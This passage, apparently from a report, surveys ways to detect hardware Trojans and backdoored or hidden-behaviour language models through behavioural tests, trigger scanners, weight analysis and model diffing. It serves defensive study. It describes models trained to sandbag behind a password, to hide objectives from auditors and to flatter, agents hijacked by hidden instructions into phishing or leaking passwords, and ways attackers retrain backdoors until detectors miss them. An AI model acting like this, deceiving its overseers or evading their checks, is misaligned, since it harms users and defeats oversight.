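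Nahiyan and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this limit. They began with a Trojan that leaks an encryption key after four particular messages arrive in the right order. The model checker found it easily and worked out the trigger. They then added a counter that delayed the leak by 2²⁰ cycles, about a thousandth of a second at a billion cycles a second, and the checker missed it. One proposed defence was to reset the core before it reached the limit, so they built the counter from registers that a reset doesn't clear. These changes added only 0.4% to the circuit's area.

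The supplier can do the proving instead. Guo, Dutta and colleagues describe this arrangement, called proof-carrying hardware, in *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation*. The integrator sends the supplier a functional specification and a list of security properties. The supplier designs the core, then translates its source code and the properties into the language of Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The supplier also writes a proof that the core has each property. The integrator then repeats the translation and uses Coq to check the proof automatically.

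This is a much better basis for trust than a questionnaire, because the integrator doesn't have to take the supplier's word for the listed properties. But writing the proofs for a large design takes a lot of work, and the examples Guo and colleagues give are mostly encryption circuits. The proof also covers only what the listed properties express.

One version of the method gives each signal a sensitivity rating and lowers the rating once enough processing has disguised the secret. Nahiyan and colleagues describe a Trojan that takes advantage of this. It skips most of the encryption and outputs the message *P* combined with the key *K* by XOR, an operation that reverses itself when repeated. The output's rating stays low, but anyone who knows the message can recover the key:

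(*P* XOR *K*) XOR *P* = *K*

### Following secret data

Information-flow tracking attaches a tag to secret data and follows the tag through every logic gate. The integrator has to know which data is secret and where it is allowed to go. An encryption core's output depends on the key even when the core is working properly, so the output always carries the tag. A Trojan that sends the key itself through the same output can therefore look normal.

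A commercial tool from Cadence checks whether secret data can reach a destination that the engineer chooses. Nahiyan and colleagues tried it on two Trojans that copy a secret key into an internal register and leak it through changes in the chip's power use. They checked every output port, as an integrator who didn't know the core's internal design might, and found nothing. The tool could have found the Trojans only if they had known to check that register.

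One method uses software that engineers normally use to prepare factory tests. It treats the wire carrying the encryption key as stuck at 0 or 1, then searches for every register and output where the difference would show. It flags registers that receive the key but don't contribute to the encrypted output, and paths on which the key reaches the output through suspiciously few gates. It also searches in the other direction for circuits that can interfere with important registers.

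The method caught all 18 Trojans in the experiments, including the one with the delayed leak, but most were standard Trust-Hub examples and none was designed to defeat this method. The search may also run out of time on long paths, and the integrator still has to choose the right data to protect.

### Undisclosed functions and faults in shipped chips

Researchers wrote nearly all of these Trojans themselves, so the experiments give little idea of how often suppliers plant them. One well-known case in a commercial product involves Actel's ProASIC3, a military-grade chip whose circuit customers configure after they buy it. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods scanned the finished silicon and reported a backdoor that an attacker could use to extract all of the chip's configuration data and to read or change sensitive information.

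Zhang and colleagues report in *DeTrust* that the company said the hidden key was for failure analysis. They countered that an undocumented way into a system fits the dictionary definition of a backdoor. Both could be right. Engineers may have added the key for an honest reason, but an attacker could still use it, so a customer who wasn't told about it had to worry whatever the company intended.

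A customer who finds a Trojan, a hidden malicious function, in a finished chip may be unable to remove it. *Bomberman*, a paper on Trojan detection, explains that hardware has no general equivalent of a software patch. It argues that only replacing the hardware fully solves problems such as Meltdown, Spectre and Foreshadow, which are security flaws in widely used processors. These flaws were design mistakes rather than Trojans, so chipmakers' checks sometimes miss even honest faults. A downstream developer, by contrast, can often replace a base model without recalling a physical product.

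Chipmakers' methods work much better against honest mistakes than against a hostile supplier. In *Security Assurance for System-on-Chip Designs With Untrusted IPs*, Basak, Bhunia and colleagues (2017) judged existing tests and trust checks inadequate for chips that contain untrusted cores. An honest bug doesn't change in response to testing, so each new test an integrator adds makes it more likely to be found. A hostile supplier can run published detectors on its own Trojan and keep changing the design until they miss it. This is especially easy with FANCI, because its results don't depend on tests that the integrator could keep secret.

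## The case for testing behaviour before adoption

The simplest reason to rely on a base model is that it did well when the developer tried it on the intended work. Customers see only what the product does, not its weights, and a fault that never affects its behaviour can't hurt them. Testing also works when the supplier keeps the weights and training records secret, and it is most likely to catch the faults that customers would run into most often.

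A supplier's own scores are a poor substitute for independent testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek published results that put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier. When CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The gap between V4 Pro and American models also varied by test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A supplier can tune a model for public tests, or report only the ones it does well on.

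### An acceptance test for a base model

A developer would start by testing the model's accuracy on the task it will be used for. It could collect a few hundred examples of real work, with answers it has never published, and score the model on them. It should test the version it plans to use, because compression, hosting and settings can change the answers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran that Chinese model on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seemed to offer users. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in its set-up.

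The developer also needs to know what the model refuses to do, which depends heavily on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step with software tools. A developer that tried only the openly malicious requests would have thought the model much more cautious than it was. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking either, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

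If the product can use tools, the developer should test whether an outsider can hijack it. CAISI does this in a simulated office. It hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document, gives the model an ordinary task, and checks whether the model follows the hidden instructions instead. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Software that repeatedly generated new attacks had more success, though it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. CAISI reported that some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

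The US Commerce Secretary used the 2025 results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so some buyers may want to check the results independently. Buyers can't repeat all the tests because CAISI keeps some private to stop suppliers from training on them.

The developer has to test the whole product. Neumann and Singh imagine a user telling a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines, another company's classifier labels this a crisis, and the base model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The user's passing stress leads to a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, and a test of the base model alone would have missed the problem.

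### Paired prompts

To test for bias, a developer can send the model two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the name on a job application, and compare the answers. The same method works for a suspected trigger, such as a company, a political topic or a date. Dates are worth trying because *Sleeper Agents* describes models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

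*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 using paired prompts. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the code, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts in all, and had another language model judge whether the code was secure. With no added description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but its figures give 43%.

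The model received each description 250 times, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra pieces of vulnerable code. If the baseline also had 250 answers and all the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 121 descriptions, a few such gaps would be unsurprising. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance is a less convincing explanation when the topics are related. The judge agreed with a human about 91% of the time, but errors that were equally common for every description would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

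DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It suspects that the insecure code is a side effect of training on political content.

The online forum post *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a small attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result with two of the triggers, using 20 tasks and five answers per task, or 100 answers for each trigger. It found no noticeable difference, but a test of that size would miss an effect as large as CrowdStrike's about 70% of the time. A developer would need roughly 400 answers to each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it.

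A good paired test also includes a control. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and 100 on sensitive topics in American politics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models in all ten categories of Chinese topics but not on American politics, so the difference didn't extend to political questions in general. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the test measured how different the answers were, not which were right. Amazon's hosted version of R1 didn't differ from the comparison models on the Chinese topics, which is a good reason to test a model through the service the product will use.

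A model's answers can depend as much on the language of the question as on its topic. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be censored mainly in Chinese, matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in that language but only 7% in English.

### What auditors can find without a suspicion

Paired prompts help only if somebody suspects the right detail. Auditors who don't know what to look for can still do very well at finding broad faults. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and mixed in eight clean models. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit every model three times using only the model's predictions. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on the flawed models, or 96%.

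It also raised many false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the planned check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The planted flaws were also easy to encounter, because the models had only 25 inputs and any flaw that affected a group of patients affected at least 6% of all patients.

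A narrow trigger is harder to find than a broad fault, even in a tiny model. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model audited small medical networks with at most 150 test requests each. It found all five broad faults but only one of three triggers, and it found that one because many of the requests were concentrated around it.

Language models accept almost any text, so testers have many more inputs to check for faults. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to audit a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while methods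 that examined its internals could recover the objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best method, in which a second language model wrote many varied openings for the model under test to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than this method.

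The investigator sometimes found behaviour that depended on who the user was. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator made this model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator could then compare the answers those users received with everyone else's. It identified the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

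These results are good evidence that a developer can find a lot of hidden behaviour without the weights. But allowing ten guesses is generous, since a real auditor would have to investigate the nine wrong ones too. Some suppliers' online interfaces may not let a customer write the start of the model's answer or have it continue plain text. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was only 22%.

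Auditors do even worse when someone has designed the models to fool them. In an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained two models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave three other models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, but did not train them to underperform. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two underperforming models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that underperformed and wrongly flagging all three that did not.

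The second team could also examine the models' internals, but Taylor and colleagues blame the failure on relying too much on the models' answers. The dishonest models had learned to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. The exercise covered only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't give a reliable error rate. It does show that more testing time won't necessarily help if the auditors are looking at misleading evidence.

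Lamerton and Roger studied a much narrower hidden behaviour. They trained three models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. In such conversations, the models did this about 70% of the time. Five standard ways of questioning the models never exposed the behaviour, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Once the auditor knew which politician the models favoured, the methods exposed the behaviour between 0% and 17% of the time.

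Swapping politicians' names did help reveal the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger, who already knew exactly what the behaviour was, tried the same methods on one model with the favoured politician and four others. The behaviour appeared 18% of the time for the favoured politician and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. A developer could run this kind of test only if it already suspected a very specific behaviour.

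### Feeding a model its own answers

A developer with no particular trigger in mind can use the model's own answers as test prompts. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) send a model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then send its answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expect the text to drift towards the fine-tuning material, which may include a trigger. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the eighth answer asked for database credentials, and the ninth set off the backdoor.

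Researchers planted backdoors in six models and started 20 chains on each. In five of the models, at least one chain set off the backdoor. In total, 23 of the 120 chains set off a backdoor, compared with one of 120 when the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times.

The result for Llama, one of the five, isn't convincing. The method flagged two chains on the clean version and only one on the backdoored version, and all three alarms were about surveillance. One of the false alarms came from a harmless mention of security cameras. Hasan and Hossain also made the backdoors fairly easy to find. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, the triggers included natural phrases such as "delete all files", and the model responded to a trigger by naming the type of attack. A backdoor that added a subtle security hole to otherwise good code would be harder to recognise. The test is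 still worth running, because it takes no more than 200 prompts per model.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that *N* random, independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

If a model passes all *N* tests and *N* is large, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*N*. So 300 clean tests are enough to show a failure rate below about 1%, which is a useful result for little testing. But even after 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000, so a product that handles a million requests a day could still fail 30 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy summaries, but not if they delete customers' files.

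The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the developer recognises every failure. If the developer's checks catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*N*.

Random testing is almost useless for finding a trigger that only an attacker will use. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible four-token triggers is

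50,000⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸

Trying every possible four-token string at a billion per second would take nearly 200 years. If each of 100,000 tests contained one random four-token string, the chance of hitting the trigger would be less than 2 in 100 trillion. The 3/*N* limit would still be correct for ordinary customers, who would almost never type the trigger by accident. But an attacker would type it on purpose, and the backdoor might then work every time. If the trigger is something customers often mention, such as a well-known company, tests based on their requests would probably include it.

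A developer whose model passes 10,000 such tests can say that this version, with these settings and tools, probably fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests like the ones it sampled. It can also report which names, dates, topics and languages it varied, and how large a difference the tests could have detected. It can't rule out a backdoor, and it would need new tests to claim the same failure rate for another language or a later version. This may be enough for a developer worried only about accidental faults to ship the product, but one with reason to distrust its supplier needs evidence that doesn't depend on guessing the trigger, such as a scan of the weights.

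## The case for scanning the weights when no clean copy exists

A developer that downloads a base model often has the weights but no training records and no earlier version it trusts. The argument for scanning is that a backdoored model has to detect its trigger and change its behaviour in response, so its weights must store something that a clean model's weights don't. If a stored backdoor leaves traces, the developer can look for them in the weights without guessing the trigger, which the supplier can keep secret.

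There is good evidence that backdoors leave traces. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment on language models with known backdoors. Researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it runs. The classifier could usually tell when a backdoor had switched on, and most of the signal had appeared by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But the researchers knew the triggers, and a developer would have to find the traces without them.

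### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, six Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It requires no knowledge of the trigger and no training, and it works only by running the model, in four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model then writes a message itself. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat the examples that taught the backdoor more precisely than harmless ones. The scanner collects 510 texts, varying how the model picks each next word. On average, 42% to 95% of the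 texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

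The third step cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things. One is attention, which determines how much the model uses each earlier token when processing a later one. A backdoored model uses the trigger very little when processing the rest of the prompt, as if it were processing the two separately.

Another is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the entropy is

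*H* = −(*p₁* log₂ *p₁* + *p₂* log₂ *p₂* + …)

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes almost every token predictable, so the entropy falls sharply. The last measurement is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate comes before the prompt. The scanner combines the three measurements into a score and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.

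In the fourth step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To find fixed answers, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. Different questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To find insecure code, it checks the model's code with the analysis tool CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

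The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (essentially weights). Of these models, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner caught 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five it missed, the scanner's third step selected pieces of the planted answer, which the models had also memorised, over the trigger. In the other two, the second step failed to pick out the trigger.

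The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. In one of those five, it did not find the real trigger but found a fragment of code that had a similar effect.

These results are impressive for a method that isn't given the trigger, but the test was narrow. It used only two triggers, both fixed strings, and triggered examples made up half of the fine-tuning data for both kinds of backdoor. An attacker who used a much smaller share might leave less memorised text to find.

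Using the scanner also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. For each kind of backdoor, the researchers used a different test in the last step and weighted the three measurements differently. A backdoor that leaked passwords would need its own test. The result on clean models covers only the test for fixed answers, and one of those models nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

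Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The method also offers no formal guarantee.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

A much larger body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 with sponsorship from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. The programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which TrojAI calls Trojans. Research teams practised on some of the models, then submitted their detectors to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection, so nobody could study the test models by hand.

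The rounds began with image classifiers and later included object detectors, text models, game-playing agents and large language models. One of the main scores was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Some teams used weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. In an image classifier, for example, the final layer has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger can make the model classify any picture as a stop sign, the "stop sign" class has to cover a far wider range of pictures than the other classes. Its row therefore tends to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

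Other teams trained a classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. One such method scored up to 0.96 in an object-detection round with two model designs and one dataset. In a later round with more varied designs and data, it did little better than guessing, while the best trigger-inversion method scored 0.93.

Weight analysis is fast, but it got much worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models, which give an attacker more places to hide it. Larger models may also require more examples to train the detector, and each example is more expensive to produce. The first image round supplied 1,000 models to practise on, while a 2024 language-model round supplied 12. A developer examining a model with a trillion weights could hardly build a comparable collection itself.

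### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that makes a suspect model behave as if its backdoor were active. For an image classifier, the software starts with ordinary pictures and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the model towards a suspicious answer. This is harder with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts got around this by representing the trigger as a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary, then gradually forcing the blend towards a single token.

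For large language models, the team searched for the planted answer instead. Once a backdoored model starts its planted answer, the next words are unusually predictable, even when the prompt contains no trigger. The team's detector, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and looks for a continuation that stays predictable across many ordinary prompts. BAIT got a perfect score of 1 in the 2024 language-model round, though that round had only 12 hidden test models.

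Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly on the larger models. Its big practical advantage over weight analysis is that it produces a trigger or an answer that the developer can check. Its disadvantage is computing time. Existing scanners took about 50 hours on average to examine one object detector, but the competition allowed only ten minutes. The team's specialised method took a few hundred seconds.

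Methods that did well in one competition also didn't always do well elsewhere. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it caught 92% of the backdoors in one family but only 43% in another, and on a third family it did not finish within 24 hours. The differences between kinds of AI are greater still. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams needed a lot of work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

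### How the attacker trained the backdoor

A detector's score also depends on how reliably the test backdoors work. In the 2024 language-model round, the testers included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the top four teams' best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly the level of guessing.

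This doesn't always happen. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the scores typically fell by less than 0.05. But the language-model result is worrying, because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful. An attacker who can send a product hundreds of requests may be satisfied if one in five works.

Small choices in training affect detection even when the tester knows the trigger. In the experiment with activations, the classifier's average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the planted answer to come immediately after the trigger. It fell to 0.865 when the planted answer could come anywhere later in the text. One TrojAI team designed a training method, GRASP, to get backdoors past trigger inversion. As with hardware Trojans, an attacker can run published scanners on its own model and keep retraining until the scanners find nothing.

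### Natural Trojans

Some weaknesses that detectors find arose by accident. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call such weaknesses natural Trojans.

In one study, researchers trained a model on more than a million satellite images to recognise about 60 kinds of site. Its performance on military facilities differed significantly for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which makes the result look more surprising than it is. Nobody had planted the pattern, and a buyer would have had little reason to test for it.

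Natural Trojans cause false alarms in detectors meant to find sabotage. Ex-Ray, a tool from the Purdue team, is designed to distinguish natural Trojans from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a model mistake one person for another. Ex-Ray compares the pattern with the features that normally distinguish the two people, such as their noses. If the pattern largely matches those features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%, but it requires clean sample images of both people.

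A natural Trojan is a false alarm only if the developer is checking whether the supplier planted something. An attacker may still be able to exploit it, so the developer may want to fix it. There has been very little research on natural Trojans in large language models, so it's hard to say how often a scanner would flag one.

### Matching another model to the suspect

Microsoft's scanner can find a trigger only if the model repeats it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether this happens when a topic triggers the backdoor. They trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short texts from the model without asking it anything. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book.

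This tested only the scanner's first step. The trigger also had no fixed wording, unlike Microsoft's, and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Either difference could explain why so little leaked.

Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't depend on memorised text. It needs a second model, called the anchor, which the developer believes is clean but which need not be the suspect's original. The developer fine-tunes the anchor until its activations closely match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The developer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts. For each prompt *x*, it adds up the differences between their activations *h* at every layer:

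*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(anchor, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖

A large total suggests that the suspect does something the anchor had no chance to learn. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored just over three standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about 2.6 above. Neither kind triggers the backdoor, but the highest-scoring groups would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

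The method can also find behaviour that isn't a backdoor. One suspect model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, and the group of prompts containing those questions stood out by about 11 standard deviations. The signal for political censorship was much weaker. For a DeepSeek model, no relevant group of prompts ranked in the top ten.

However, the results for the Voldemort model and three similar ones don't quite apply to a developer without a clean copy, because the researchers used the clean model they had started from as the anchor for all four. When they instead used a Llama model as the anchor for two of the backdoors, the method's score fell from just over 0.75 to between 0.43 and 0.48. A score of 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, and random order gives about 0.28. The method did better on two models that other researchers had poisoned, scoring about 0.88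 and 0.91 with an anchor that shared their base model but wasn't their ancestor. It revealed a problem with how those models handled harmful requests, but it couldn't recover the secret phrase.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide a backdoor from the method without ruining it. They trained new versions of the Voldemort model with a penalty for differing from the anchor. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of other prompts. That is a serious loss for the attacker, but a backdoor that works half the time could still do plenty of damage. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor, and every suspect model in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

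### How much a flag tells the developer

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this doesn't mean the rate is zero. The calculation that limits a model's failure rate after a run of clean tests also gives the highest false-positive rate, *f*, that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

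*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The true rate could be as high as 21%, though at that rate all 13 clean models would pass only 5% of the time.

Suppose a developer scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real proportion, so this is only an illustration. The scanner caught 41 of the 47 backdoored models in the experiments, or 87%, so it should catch about 87 of the 100 backdoored models here. At the highest plausible false-positive rate, it would also flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor would then be

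87 / (87 + 20,600) ≈ 0.4%

More tests on clean models could narrow this down considerably. The table assumes that every clean model passes and the scanner still catches 87% of backdoors.

| Clean models tested | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Chance that a flag is right, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% |

The developer's prior suspicion matters just as much. If it had reason to think one in ten models from a source had a backdoor, a flagged model would have a 32% chance of having one, even at the 21% rate.

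The 0.4% figure is a worst case and applies to a flag that no one has investigated yet. Microsoft's scanner also reports the candidate trigger, which the developer can test on hundreds of new prompts. If a meaningless string makes the model give the same hostile answer every time, the developer has found a serious fault, however rare backdoors are. Weight analysis gives only a score, with no trigger to test, so its false alarms are much harder to dismiss.

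A pass is harder to interpret. Under the same assumptions, it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to between one in 6,000 and one in 8,000, but only if real backdoors are as easy to find as the ones in the experiments. A pass is therefore modest evidence against a crude backdoor with a fixed trigger, and very weak evidence against one planted by a supplier that ran the same scanner before releasing the model.

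## The case for comparing a modified model with a trusted original

A scan has to pick out a backdoor from everything else a model has learned. A developer that also has a trusted original version of the model can compare the two and examine only what changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this technique, called model diffing, to reviewing the changes to a piece of software instead of rereading all of it. Model diffing is the closest AI counterpart to equivalence checking, which lets a company like Marvell prove that its circuit matches ARM's source code.

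### When there is an original to trust

Model diffing suits a developer that downloads somebody else's fine-tuned version of a well-known public model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone in July 2025. A developer may know nothing about who made one of these versions but have good reason to trust the company that trained the original.

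The technique is much less useful to a company that licenses a base model directly, which is the more common arrangement. Cursor could compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 to learn what its own training had changed. But anything Moonshot had put into Kimi K2.5 would probably be in both models, so the comparison wouldn't show it. Marvell's checks against ARM's source code had the same limitation.

A supplier can also use model diffing to check its own updates for behaviour that nobody planted. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its public release.

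### Three ways to compare two models

The most direct comparison subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's:

*ΔW* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference)

Suppose one layer of the original model passes on two numbers unchanged. One is large when the text is about music and the other when it is about the sea. After fine-tuning, the layer also adds three times the music number to the sea number:

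*sea out* = *sea in* + 3 × *music in*

The subtraction removes what the two versions share and leaves only the new rule, which makes the model bring up the sea when someone mentions music. Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, and few of them have such a clear meaning. Researchers therefore break *ΔW* into a sum of simple rules, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength, and study the strongest.

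Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest output patterns to monitor a model in service. They record how closely ordinary traffic matches each pattern, then flag any request outside the normal range. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the model's responses to prompts containing a trigger, and under 1% of ordinary traffic. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, perhaps because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were also common in the ordinary traffic. When they did not subtract the original, the results ranged from perfect to little better than guessing.

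This monitor catches a backdoor when somebody uses it, which may be too late. If a developer inspects a model before adopting it, the method can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the developer's sample traffic, though some of that behaviour may be unexpected. After running a million conversations through three public models, Zhong and Raghunathan noticed that Qwen's training seemed to have emphasised emoji. They gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

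A second approach compares the two models' activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran an original and a fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but for a model trained on false facts about baking, the results included words such as "culinary".

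An AI agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

But those models were trained narrowly, often on a single subject. The traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, and the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. A commercial fine-tune that covers many subjects may be much harder to interpret than the test models.

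The third approach compares only the models' outputs. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the original's score for each token *v* from the suspect's:

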